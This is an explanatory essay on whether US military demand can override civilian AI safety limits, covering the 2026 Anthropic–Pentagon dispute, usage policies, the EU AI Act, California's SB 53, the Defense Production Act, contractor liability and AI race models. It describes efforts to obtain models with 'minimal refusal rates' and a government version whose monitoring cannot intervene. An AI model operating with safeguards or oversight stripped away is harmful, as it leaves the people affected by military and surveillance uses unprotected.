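# Can military demand for AI override civilian safety standards?

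## What counts as a civilian safety standard, and what overriding one would mean

On 24 February 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the AI company Anthropic three days to allow the military "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. If the company refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk (a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security) and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president prioritise defence orders and direct industry in other ways. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth made the designation. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held the designation unlawful in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

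The episode is one example of the wider question of whether military demand can override the limits meant to prevent AI models from causing harm, and if so, whether it does so only for the military or for everyone. Armed forces now buy frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, from the same companies that serve the public. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where the main buyer is the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025).

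A civilian safety standard is a limit that applies to a product in ordinary civilian life and is meant to prevent harm. A legislature, a regulator or the developer may set it. Overriding a standard means setting it aside in any way because of military demand.

### Who sets the limits

Statutes and regulations bind everyone within their scope, whether or not they agreed to them, and courts can enforce them. US federal law contains few such limits written for AI in war. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, go so far as to say that neither federal law nor executive policy meaningfully addresses the risks of bringing AI into warfighting. The Brennan Center advocates tighter rules, and others may judge the gap to be smaller. General law applies in any case: the Constitution, surveillance statutes and the laws of war bind the military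 whatever tool it uses. An "any lawful use" clause, a contract term that lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, points to this body of law and to nothing beyond it. ("All lawful uses" means the same.)

Developers also set their own limits, and the litigation over Claude produced an unusually detailed account of them. According to the court, the commercial version has three layers of protection. First, Anthropic trains the model to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers and users intend. One result is refusal, where the model declines a user's request. Second, monitoring software looks for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Third, users accept a usage policy, which is a set of contract terms listing the uses the developer forbids.

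Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has only some of this protection. Its monitoring software records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot intervene. By January 2026 the usage policy for military work was also looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing those two prohibitions and cannot directly see how the military uses the model, which is why the court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". The policy binds the parties that accepted it as a contract. Training and monitoring have no legal force, though a model's refusal may stop a user more effectively than a contract clause that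 nobody can check.

The military also has its own rules on responsible use and on test and evaluation, the checks that a system works and is safe before and after it enters service. These rules remain when a civilian standard does not bind, but they are not civilian safety standards themselves, since they never applied to civilian life. The best known, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or any system that is not a weapon, so it would not apply to a chatbot that drafts intelligence summaries.

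A directive is an order to the department's own staff. The department first issued this one in 2012, revised it in 2023, and can revise it again without a vote in Congress. Its AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020, have even less force. Toh and Ayoub note that the principles are not legally binding in themselves, although the department may write them into directives or contracts. It has done so at least once. According to the Department of Defense's summary, the 2023 directive calls for AI in weapon systems to be consistent with the principles.

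Officials can also waive a requirement, which means deciding not to apply it in a given case. The Biden administration's 2024 national security memorandum on AI, for instance, allowed an agency's chief AI officer to waive its risk-management practices for a year at a time and to renew the waiver indefinitely.

Such rules also need people to carry them out. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan incomplete in April 2026. The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts as of February. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

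### Three forms of override

An override takes one of three forms, and an ordinary truck can illustrate all of them.

An **exemption** frees military use from a standard that still binds civilian use, as when a country requires airbags in every truck on sale but lets its army buy trucks without them. Exemptions are the easiest form of override to establish because they are usually written into the scope clause of a statute, regulation or contract. Developers can grant them, as legislatures can. The looser usage policy for Claude Gov was an exemption, and Anthropic had agreed to it before the February ultimatum. Waivers are harder to trace because officials need not publish them. Congress began requiring reports on waivers of Directive 3000.09 only in 2025, and those reports go to the congressional defence committees.

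**Supplier pressure** occurs when the military uses a contract, threat or legal compulsion to get a supplier to drop or change a standard in what it sells to the military. For example, a truck maker might voluntarily fit a speed limiter to all its vehicles, and the army might threaten to drop it as a supplier unless it removes the limiter from army orders. Showing supplier pressure requires the terms before and after the change, and evidence linking the change to the military's demand, such as correspondence, successive drafts or a deadline.

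A change in terms is weak evidence without that link. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that OpenAI explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses until about 2024, and that Google reversed a comparable ban on weapons and surveillance the following year. Both companies may have dropped their bans simply because they wanted the business.

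A military demand is also weak evidence of an override unless someone can show that the supplier gave way. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that the outlet obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The document defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said that it was not the final version. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase "minimal refusal rates" and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. If so, the military asked for a weaker standard and did not get it in writing. The signed contract would show whether the phrase was removed, but neither side had released it when the article appeared.

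The truck maker might then decide that two production lines cost too much, and drop the limiter from every truck it sells. Or the army's trucks, without limiters, might share the public road. Either would be **spillover**, in which changing a standard for military reasons also changes what civilians get or are exposed to. Spillover is the hardest form to prove, because one must show that the civilian product or rule changed after the military one and rule out other causes, such as commercial competition or a change of government. For AI, useful evidence would include a supplier's public usage policies before and after a military contract, refusal rates in the public version of its model, and the reasons legislators give for loosening a rule.

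Separate versions of a model make spillover less likely. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, a problem Anthropic then worked to fix. Evidently, having a looser government version had not removed refusals from the commercial one. But the separation is incomplete. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, announced an agreement to offer Claude Gov, a version made for national security users, to the civilian executive branch, the legislature and the judiciary. Speed may also make the versions harder to keep separate. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's summary of the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy memorandum, reports that the department wants new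 models within 30 days of their public release, and suggests that suppliers may have to consider separate products for military and civilian customers.

### Is a usage policy really a "standard"?

Few people would object to calling an airbag law a standard. A vendor's usage policy is more contentious.

On one view it is a private contract term that should not bind an elected government. Voters choose the president, Congress funds and oversees the armed forces, and courts hear complaints against them. Nobody elects a software company, and it can rewrite its terms when it likes. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other vendors would never hold a veto over it, and President Trump accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Part of this argument also appeals to critics of the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the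 AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that private corporations were gaining power over decisions in war that are "ultimately state obligations", and she included in this the guardrails that constrain a state's military use of AI. (She was equally worried by the idea of special, looser guardrails for national security.)

On the other view, a usage policy fills a gap where no law yet exists. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* gives his example of mass surveillance through commercial data sets. Toh and Ayoub report that the Defense Intelligence Agency has already bought smartphone location data, and argue that much of the data the military buys this way may include information about Americans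 that the government should need a warrant to obtain. A clause that permits "all lawful uses" gives no protection against uses that existing law does not cover.

Anthropic refused to drop its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, and the democratic objection applies more strongly to the second. Anthropic defended the first mainly on the grounds that Claude could not yet do the job reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. That is a claim about the product, like a crane's load rating. A buyer may dispute the rating with its own evidence, but the manufacturer is not trying to run the building site by stating it. The prohibition on mass surveillance rests more on a judgement that the law protects Americans too little, which is a question for legislatures. The reply is that Congress has not answered it, and until it does, either the vendor's default or the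 department's will apply.

The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another vendor. The court treated the Pentagon's freedom to choose its vendor as undisputed. Calling a usage policy a standard means only that it limits harm in ordinary use, and does not settle whether the policy should bind a government that wants the product on other terms.

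### How the Pentagon buys commercial AI

The Pentagon gets access to these models in several ways, which affect who agrees to a limit and who can check it. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The companies were to build prototype AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, for uses from warfighting to office administration. These awards are "other transaction" agreements, a type of contract that Congress exempted from many procurement rules to attract suppliers from outside the defence industry. Spending through such agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to government auditors cited by Toh and Ayoub.

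Under the agreement terms that The Intercept obtained, the companies not only sell software to the Pentagon but also brief it on the performance and likely risks of their models. In return, they may receive briefings on military missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". These briefings are one way military priorities could influence commercial products, although the wording alone does not show that they have.

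Much military use of AI goes through intermediaries. The department has used Claude Gov since March 2025 on the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and defence contractors build Claude into their own products. CDAO also offers commercial models through an Army workspace powered by the company Ask Sage, and inside existing military software such as the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders identify targets. Large cloud companies often supply the underlying computing. In 2022, Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services won a shared contract worth up to $9 billion. When an intermediary resells a model, the developer's usage policy may bind the reseller directly and the model's users only indirectly.

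Classified networks need separate approval. The Pentagon grades computing environments by "Impact Level". Level 5 covers the most sensitive unclassified data, and levels 6 and 7 cover the classified networks. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the department announced agreements to put companies' systems on level 6 and 7 networks for "lawful operational use". The companies were SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, with Oracle added as the eighth.

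The terms behind the shared phrase may differ. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, called guardrails "negotiable" and that some of the companies did not yet have formal contracts. Outsiders can hardly compare the terms. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, sent in July, US senator Warren (2026) objected that the department had released no meaningful information about contractual guardrails.

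GenAI.mil is a platform for everyday work, open to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Hegseth launched it on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) summarised his memorandum, which told staff to bring the platform into their daily work immediately. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported that it had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026. Versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August. According to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, staff can use the military edition of ChatGPT for unclassified planning, logistics and administration, including filling out travel forms. Officials had meant to add Claude as well. The Pentagon first told Anthropic to remove its usage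 restrictions during the talks about GenAI.mil in autumn 2025.

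## What the laws exempt and what emergency powers allow

The European Union's AI Act exempts military use, so European defence ministries do not need to press for an exemption. The United States has no comparable federal law, though a few states regulate the developers of frontier models. If a developer refuses to sell something the president wants, the president can turn to emergency powers that Congress wrote in 1950 with factories in mind.

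### One model, a ministry and a hospital

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems insofar as they are supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors doing defence work as well as the army. According to Recital 24, it exists because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and because international law is a better framework for governing lethal force. Recitals guide courts in interpreting an EU law but are not binding by themselves.

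The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. Suppose a developer sells the same AI system to a defence ministry, which uses it to select targets, and to a hospital, which uses it to decide which emergency patients to treat first. Because the system is sold for both an excluded purpose and a civilian one, under the recital it falls within the Act and the developer must make it comply. The Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. Once the high-risk duties apply, the developer will have to manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and show that the system is accurate enough. The hospital will have its own duties as the user.

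The Act does not cover the ministry's use of the product to select targets, even though it covers the product itself. The ministry may still benefit from the civilian rules, because the developer makes only one product and builds it to the hospital's standard.

Suppose the ministry pays for a separate version that the developer sells to nobody else. The Act does not cover that version. If the ministry later lends it to the police, or to the hospital during a flood, the Act applies, and the recital makes whoever uses it for the civilian purpose responsible for compliance. This blocks one route to spillover only if somebody notices that the system has moved, and the Act gives regulators no power to inspect the ministry's own use. An army hospital would be a harder case, because the exemption depends on the system's purpose rather than its owner, and treating soldiers could count as defence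 or as ordinary medicine.

The Act also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, regardless of what systems others build on them. These developers must, for example, keep technical documentation, and those with the most powerful models must also assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. The military exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems, whereas the exclusion for scientific research mentions both systems and models. On a literal reading, a developer that offers its model to European civilians keeps its duties for that model even if a ministry is also a customer. The text is less clear about a model supplied only to a ministry.

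### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The duties apply to the developer, and making a model available to any outside user generally counts as deploying it, so selling to the Pentagon does not exempt a company from the law.

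The law does accommodate federal work, however. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a developer need not plan for deaths from a lawful military strike. To protect national security, developers may redact what they publish if they describe what they removed and why. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. This clause is unusual because it lets a federal official displace part of a state statute by writing an incompatible term into a contract. The word "strictly" suggests that the clause applies only when a developer cannot comply with both the act and the contract.

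New York's RAISE Act, whose final version closely follows California's law, also regulates large developers rather than particular sales. Neither state can regulate the Pentagon, since the US Constitution makes federal law supreme. States may regulate federal contractors to some extent, but they may not single them out. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a state workers' compensation law because it applied only to people working for the federal government at one nuclear site. A law that treats all large developers alike is more likely to survive a similar challenge.

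SB 53 by itself would probably not block a military demand for fewer refusals, because it does not require a model to refuse anything. It requires developers to follow their own published frameworks. If a developer promised to run certain tests on every version of its model and then gave the Pentagon an untested version, it would be in breach, and California could seek up to $1 million per violation. A framework that treated government versions separately from the start would avoid the problem.

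### How the Defense Production Act works

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, shortly after the Korean War began. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the original act had seven main powers, but Congress let four expire in 1953, including the power to requisition property. The president can therefore still use the act to make a company sell, but not to seize its property.

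The powers that matter for AI are in Title I (section 4511 in the U.S. Code). It lets the president give defence contracts priority over other contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities.

A priority order puts the government ahead of a supplier's other customers. If an AI developer's data centres were full, it would have to serve the military before a hospital, and the hospital would get slower service even though no safety standard had changed. *Priorities and Allocations*, part of the federal procurement rules, sets out two ratings for these orders. A "DO" order takes preference over unrated orders, and a "DX" order takes preference over both.

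Companies must accept rated orders unless the regulations let them refuse. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that a company may normally refuse if it does not supply the item or if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale. The Commerce Department can override either refusal. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, regards priority access to an existing product as well established, and the government uses it routinely, including for software.

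The allocation power goes further, letting the president direct the distribution of goods and services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defence. During the Korean War the government used it to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. The Commerce Department's regulations let the department require a company to reserve capacity for defence orders, cap how much of a resource may go to a given use, or divert a resource from one use to another. An allocation order for AI might reserve a share of a developer's computing capacity for the military.

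Before the president uses Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without appreciable hardship to civilians. An Energy Department rule, *§ 10.217.50 Policy* in the Code of Federal Regulations, adds that allocation should not make any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. Presidents have had little occasion to test these limits. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whom Rozenshtein cites, found that they have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

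**Who may issue orders.** The president has delegated most of these powers to different departments, depending on the resource. The *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* in the Code of Federal Regulations puts the Commerce Department in charge of industrial resources. Commerce has authorised the Pentagon to place rated orders for its own programmes but keeps the power of allocation. For energy, President Trump gave the Interior and Energy secretaries independent authority alongside Commerce, according to Mondaq's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under The Defense Production Act (Trump EO Tracker)*. Interior issued its rules in December 2026, as Headwaters Wire reported in *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026). A Secretary of War who wanted to compel an AI developer could thus send it a rated order, but only the Commerce Department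 or the president could issue an allocation order or overrule the developer's grounds for refusing.

Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, but the prospect of prison may well deter its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction.

**Immunity.** Section 4557 of the U.S. Code, *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations*, protects companies that obey an order. Nobody is liable for damages or penalties for acts that result "directly or indirectly" from complying, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

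The typical beneficiary is a manufacturer that delivers late to civilian customers because it fills military orders first. McDonnell Douglas did this to Eastern Air Lines during the Vietnam War, and Eastern won a large jury award for the late airliners. A federal appeals court reversed the judgment in *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), accepting that informal government requests for priority could excuse the delay, even without a formal order for each part.

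Courts have said much less about whether the section protects a company whose product injures someone. The words "directly or indirectly" are broad, but the harm must still result from compliance. If an order only required a developer to deliver its model by June, an error in the model would be the developer's fault. If the order required the developer to remove a safeguard, and its absence led to a death, the developer would have a much stronger case for immunity.

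**Expiry.** Most of the act's powers are temporary, and Congress has renewed them dozens of times. They lapsed for ten months in 1990 and 1991 and again in October and November 2025. They would have expired on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap funding bill moved the date to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). President Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Unless Congress acts again, the power to issue priority and allocation orders will end on 11 December. The immunity will remain in force because it comes from section 4557, which the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists among the few provisions that never expire.

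The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would renew the act for longer, to 2031, and allow Title I orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August the Senate had no companion bill. The condition might restrain a president less than it appears to, since he can declare a national emergency himself.

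Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act resembles the Defense Production Act but does not expire with it. It lets the president order articles that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, and take over the plant of a company that refuses. However, its wording fits poorly with a model that the developer also sells to the public, and "articles or materials" may not include software.

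### Could an order remove a model's limits?

Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic could have meant forcing the company to drop its usage policy without changing the model, or to retrain the model so that it no longer refuses. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth spoke of compelling Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions, which sounds more like dropping the usage policy. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), three lawyers at Jones Walker, describe the threat as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety architecture. Their description fits retraining much better than a change of contract.

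The legal case for changing the contract is fairly strong. The government could argue that Claude without the usage policy is the same model with the same capabilities, and that it only wants to buy it on different terms. It could then rely on the allocation power, which lets the president set conditions. Anthropic's looser policy for military users helps this argument because it suggests that the terms can vary while the product stays the same. The two remaining prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, were purely contractual, so removing them would not have required any engineering work.

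Anthropic could reply that the government is ordering an item the company does not supply, because its restrictions are part of the service and it has never offered Claude to anyone without them. The regulations also let a company refuse a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale", and Anthropic had kept both prohibitions throughout its military work. The Commerce Department could override both grounds for refusal, but a court might still consider whether the statute allowed it to.

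Section 4557 forbids companies from discriminating against rated orders, for instance by charging more for them. A developer might breach it if it created a new restriction for the Pentagon alone, but probably would not if it applied the same two prohibitions to all its customers.

Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government on the contract terms. He also quotes Charlie Bullock, another analyst of the act, who thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk".

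Forced retraining would be harder to defend. A model trained to behave differently looks like a new product, and the act does not plainly say that the government can order one. Some agencies have assumed that it can, and the text gives them some support because it refers to any person the president finds "capable" of performing a contract, not to companies that already make the item. But the same sentence ties that power to assuring priority for defence orders, and Baker argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant companies to make things they do not ordinarily supply. Courts have also become more sceptical of officials who claim sweeping powers under vague statutes. The Supreme Court recently relied on this principle, the major questions doctrine, when it struck down most of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs.

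The government could also argue that the act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, and that retraining Claude could count as development. It is unclear whether a court would accept this. Rozenshtein compares the situation to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old procedural law that fills gaps in the courts' powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to give the courts that authority. The Defense Production Act explicitly lets the government compel companies, so the Pentagon would start from a better position than the FBI did.

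The First Amendment might also protect a developer. If choosing how a model responds is an editorial decision, an order to remove its refusals forces the company to express something it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic curation of content is protected speech, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. Title I of the Defense Production Act also excludes contracts of employment, so the president could order a company to retrain its model but could not order its engineers to stay and do the work.

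The two demands would also have different results. If the government won only the right to use Claude without the usage policy, the model might still refuse to help with some legally permitted uses because of its training. To end those refusals, the Pentagon would have to get the company's cooperation, find a different supplier or rely on the weaker legal argument.

No court has ruled on any of this. Lawfare reported that by the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the idea and chosen instead to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so there was no order for a judge to review. The August judgment against the government concerned the designation and the accompanying bans. The closest precedent for using the act on AI is a milder Biden administration order, which relied on Title VII, the part that covers gathering information, to make developers report on their training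 and safety tests. The later rescission of that order did not resolve the question of compulsion.

A developer that received an order would most likely comply under protest and ask a court to suspend it within days. But the government might never need to issue one. Baker observes that having a power can be enough to get a result through consultation. The government would then be pressuring a supplier without any legal test, and outsiders would see only that the supplier had changed its terms.

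### Who pays when a military product does harm

A civilian harmed by a defective product can usually sue the manufacturer, which is one reason manufacturers take care. Suppliers to the US military have a special defence, which the Supreme Court defined in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988).

David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Court held that state law could not make the manufacturer liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

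1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The reasoning was that designing military equipment involves trade-offs between safety and combat effectiveness, and that the government should make them. Federal law already protects the government from lawsuits over such choices. If courts held the supplier liable instead, the supplier would raise its prices or refuse to build what the government wanted.

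The defence fits a commercial AI model badly, at least if the Pentagon buys the same product as everyone else. The Court gave the example of an official who orders standard helicopters by model number, and the helicopters happen to have hatches that open outwards. The government did not choose that feature, so it has no particular interest in protecting it. Similarly, if the Pentagon never specified how an ordinary chatbot should read maps and the chatbot misreads one, the developer could not easily blame the Pentagon's specifications.

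The developer of a custom model, by contrast, could argue that the government had made the trade-off itself if the Pentagon specified how often the model may refuse, tested the result and approved it. The developer would still have to show that the specification was "reasonably precise", which is difficult for a system whose behaviour nobody can fully list in advance. The third condition gives the developer a reason to disclose known dangers, because it loses the defence if it hides them. The briefings on model risks that the Pentagon's 2025 agreements require could therefore protect the developer as well as inform the Pentagon.

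Boyle's defence matters more because soldiers generally cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from their service, a rule the Supreme Court set in *Feres v. United States* (1950). A soldier injured by a fault in a custom model might have no one to sue, although they would receive military or veterans' benefits. *Boyle* concerned equipment, and courts have since disagreed about how far its reasoning applies to services. Most developers sell AI as a service.

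Suppliers get less help with the costs of lawsuits. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), two chemical companies asked the government to reimburse them for such costs over Agent Orange, a herbicide that US forces sprayed in Vietnam. The companies had made it to government specifications and under the Defense Production Act. When veterans sued over illnesses they linked to it, the manufacturers settled in 1984 for $180 million, of which Hercules's share was about $18.8 million.

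The Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse the companies. It found no implied promise to cover their liability to third parties, and noted that federal law generally forbids officials to make open-ended spending commitments that Congress has not funded. The companies also cited the immunity in the Defense Production Act, but the Court said this gives a company a defence when sued and does not entitle it to repayment if it ends up paying anyway.

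A developer that supplied a model without its usual limits, even under compulsion, would thus have two possible defences but no automatic right to reimbursement. Before signing, it could ask for an express promise of indemnity, which a 1958 law, Public Law 85-804, allows the government to give contractors for unusually hazardous risks. A developer with a strong bargaining position might insist on one, and the public would then pay for any harm.

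### What officials can waive and what needs a legislature

Officials can generally waive or rewrite rules that they or their predecessors made, as the Pentagon can with Directive 3000.09. Changing a published regulation usually takes longer because the agency may have to give notice and invite comments, but it does not require a vote in Congress either.

An official can waive a statute's requirement only if the statute allows it. The Defense Production Act, for instance, requires notice to Congress before the government makes large loans under it, but lets the president waive the notice during a national emergency. The House bill would remove that waiver. SB 53's conflict clause is similar, except that a state legislature has left the decision to whoever writes the federal contract.

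| Requirement | Who can set it aside for military use |
|---|---|
| Pentagon AI principles and Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon |
| A company's usual grounds for refusing a rated order | The Commerce Department |
| A developer's usage policy | The developer; possibly the president, through an untested order |
| SB 53's duties on developers | California's legislature or Congress; a federal contract, if the two strictly conflict |
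| The AI Act's rules for a product also sold to civilians | The EU's legislators |
| US surveillance statutes | Congress, or officials where a statute allows it |
| The Constitution | Nobody, short of an amendment |

Even in an emergency, a president who wanted to take control of an AI model would need authority from an act of Congress or the Constitution. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, without relying on any law that authorised it. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

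This makes the usage policy the most vulnerable limit in the table. The developer can give it up in a private negotiation, and the government has at least a plausible argument for overriding it. A statute with the same content would be much harder to remove, which is one reason Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI. He suggests that if the law itself limited autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military, and the threat to use the Defense Production Act would never have arisen.

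## What economic models and statistics say about a military buyer's influence

No statute protects a developer's usage policy, so whether the developer keeps it when the military demands a change depends largely on what the developer would lose by refusing. Game theorists have modelled how competition changes the care that developers take, and economists have measured how defence funding affects the direction of research. Their work helps explain when a developer is likely to give in to a military buyer, although neither group set out to study usage policies.

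### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first transformative AI, and several later models build on it. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Precautions therefore make a team less likely to win, but they matter less when µ is large, because differences in capability then decide most races.

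The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others pick, a situation known as a Nash equilibrium.

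In an example with µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams don't know their own capability or each other's. Both start at full safety, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, which is worth about 0.01 to it. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly riskier, which is a loss of 0.005. Because the gain is larger than the loss, both teams keep cutting until the two are equal, at a safety level of 0.5. Each team still has an even chance of winning, but the risk of disaster has risen from zero to 50%.

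With n teams, the safety level in this case is µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, and the risk is whatever remains. The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

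The risk here rises with more teams and falls with less enmity between them. In every row, it is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', which was an unexpected result. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to skip precautions.

The model has no buyer, but one is easy to add. Suppose the two teams with enmity of 0.5 learn that a defence ministry will give the winner a contract that doubles the value of success, and the loser nothing. Rescaling the payoffs so that success is again worth 1 raises enmity to 0.75. If neither team knows its own or the other's capability, the risk of disaster rises from zero to 33%. If the ministry instead paid both teams the same amount whenever the race ended without a disaster, each would have more to lose and the risk would stay at zero. How a military buyer divides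 its money may therefore matter as much as how much it spends. In 2025 the Pentagon gave four companies awards with the same ceiling, which looks more like paying both teams equally, although a threat to exclude one company brings back the incentives of paying only the winner.

### Luck, discovery and restraint

In the original model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies the model to two states building a dangerous military technology and adds luck to the outcome. "Decisiveness" is how reliably a small lead wins the race. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is then more likely to win the race.

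Luck also changes how information affects the race. States that can see each other's progress may find that they are far apart, in which case neither gains much by rushing. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is safer than secrecy except when decisiveness is high. They cite the missile race of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

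Customers may also punish a careless developer. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which a team that ignores safety may be found out, and then nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. This check is probably weaker for military sales, because the public cannot see what a model does on a classified network and so cannot stop buying in protest. The military can still find faults through its own tests, but it may not object to the same things a civilian customer would.

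*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models whether developers can hold back on their own when they must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same pool of resources, more of it goes to speed. Firms may race even when they expect the result to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by someone else would hit them anyway. But a firm that can credibly commit to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A government project that put safety first could have a similar effect. The model does not rule out a defence ministry taking this role, if it is willing to pay for safety and wait for the result.

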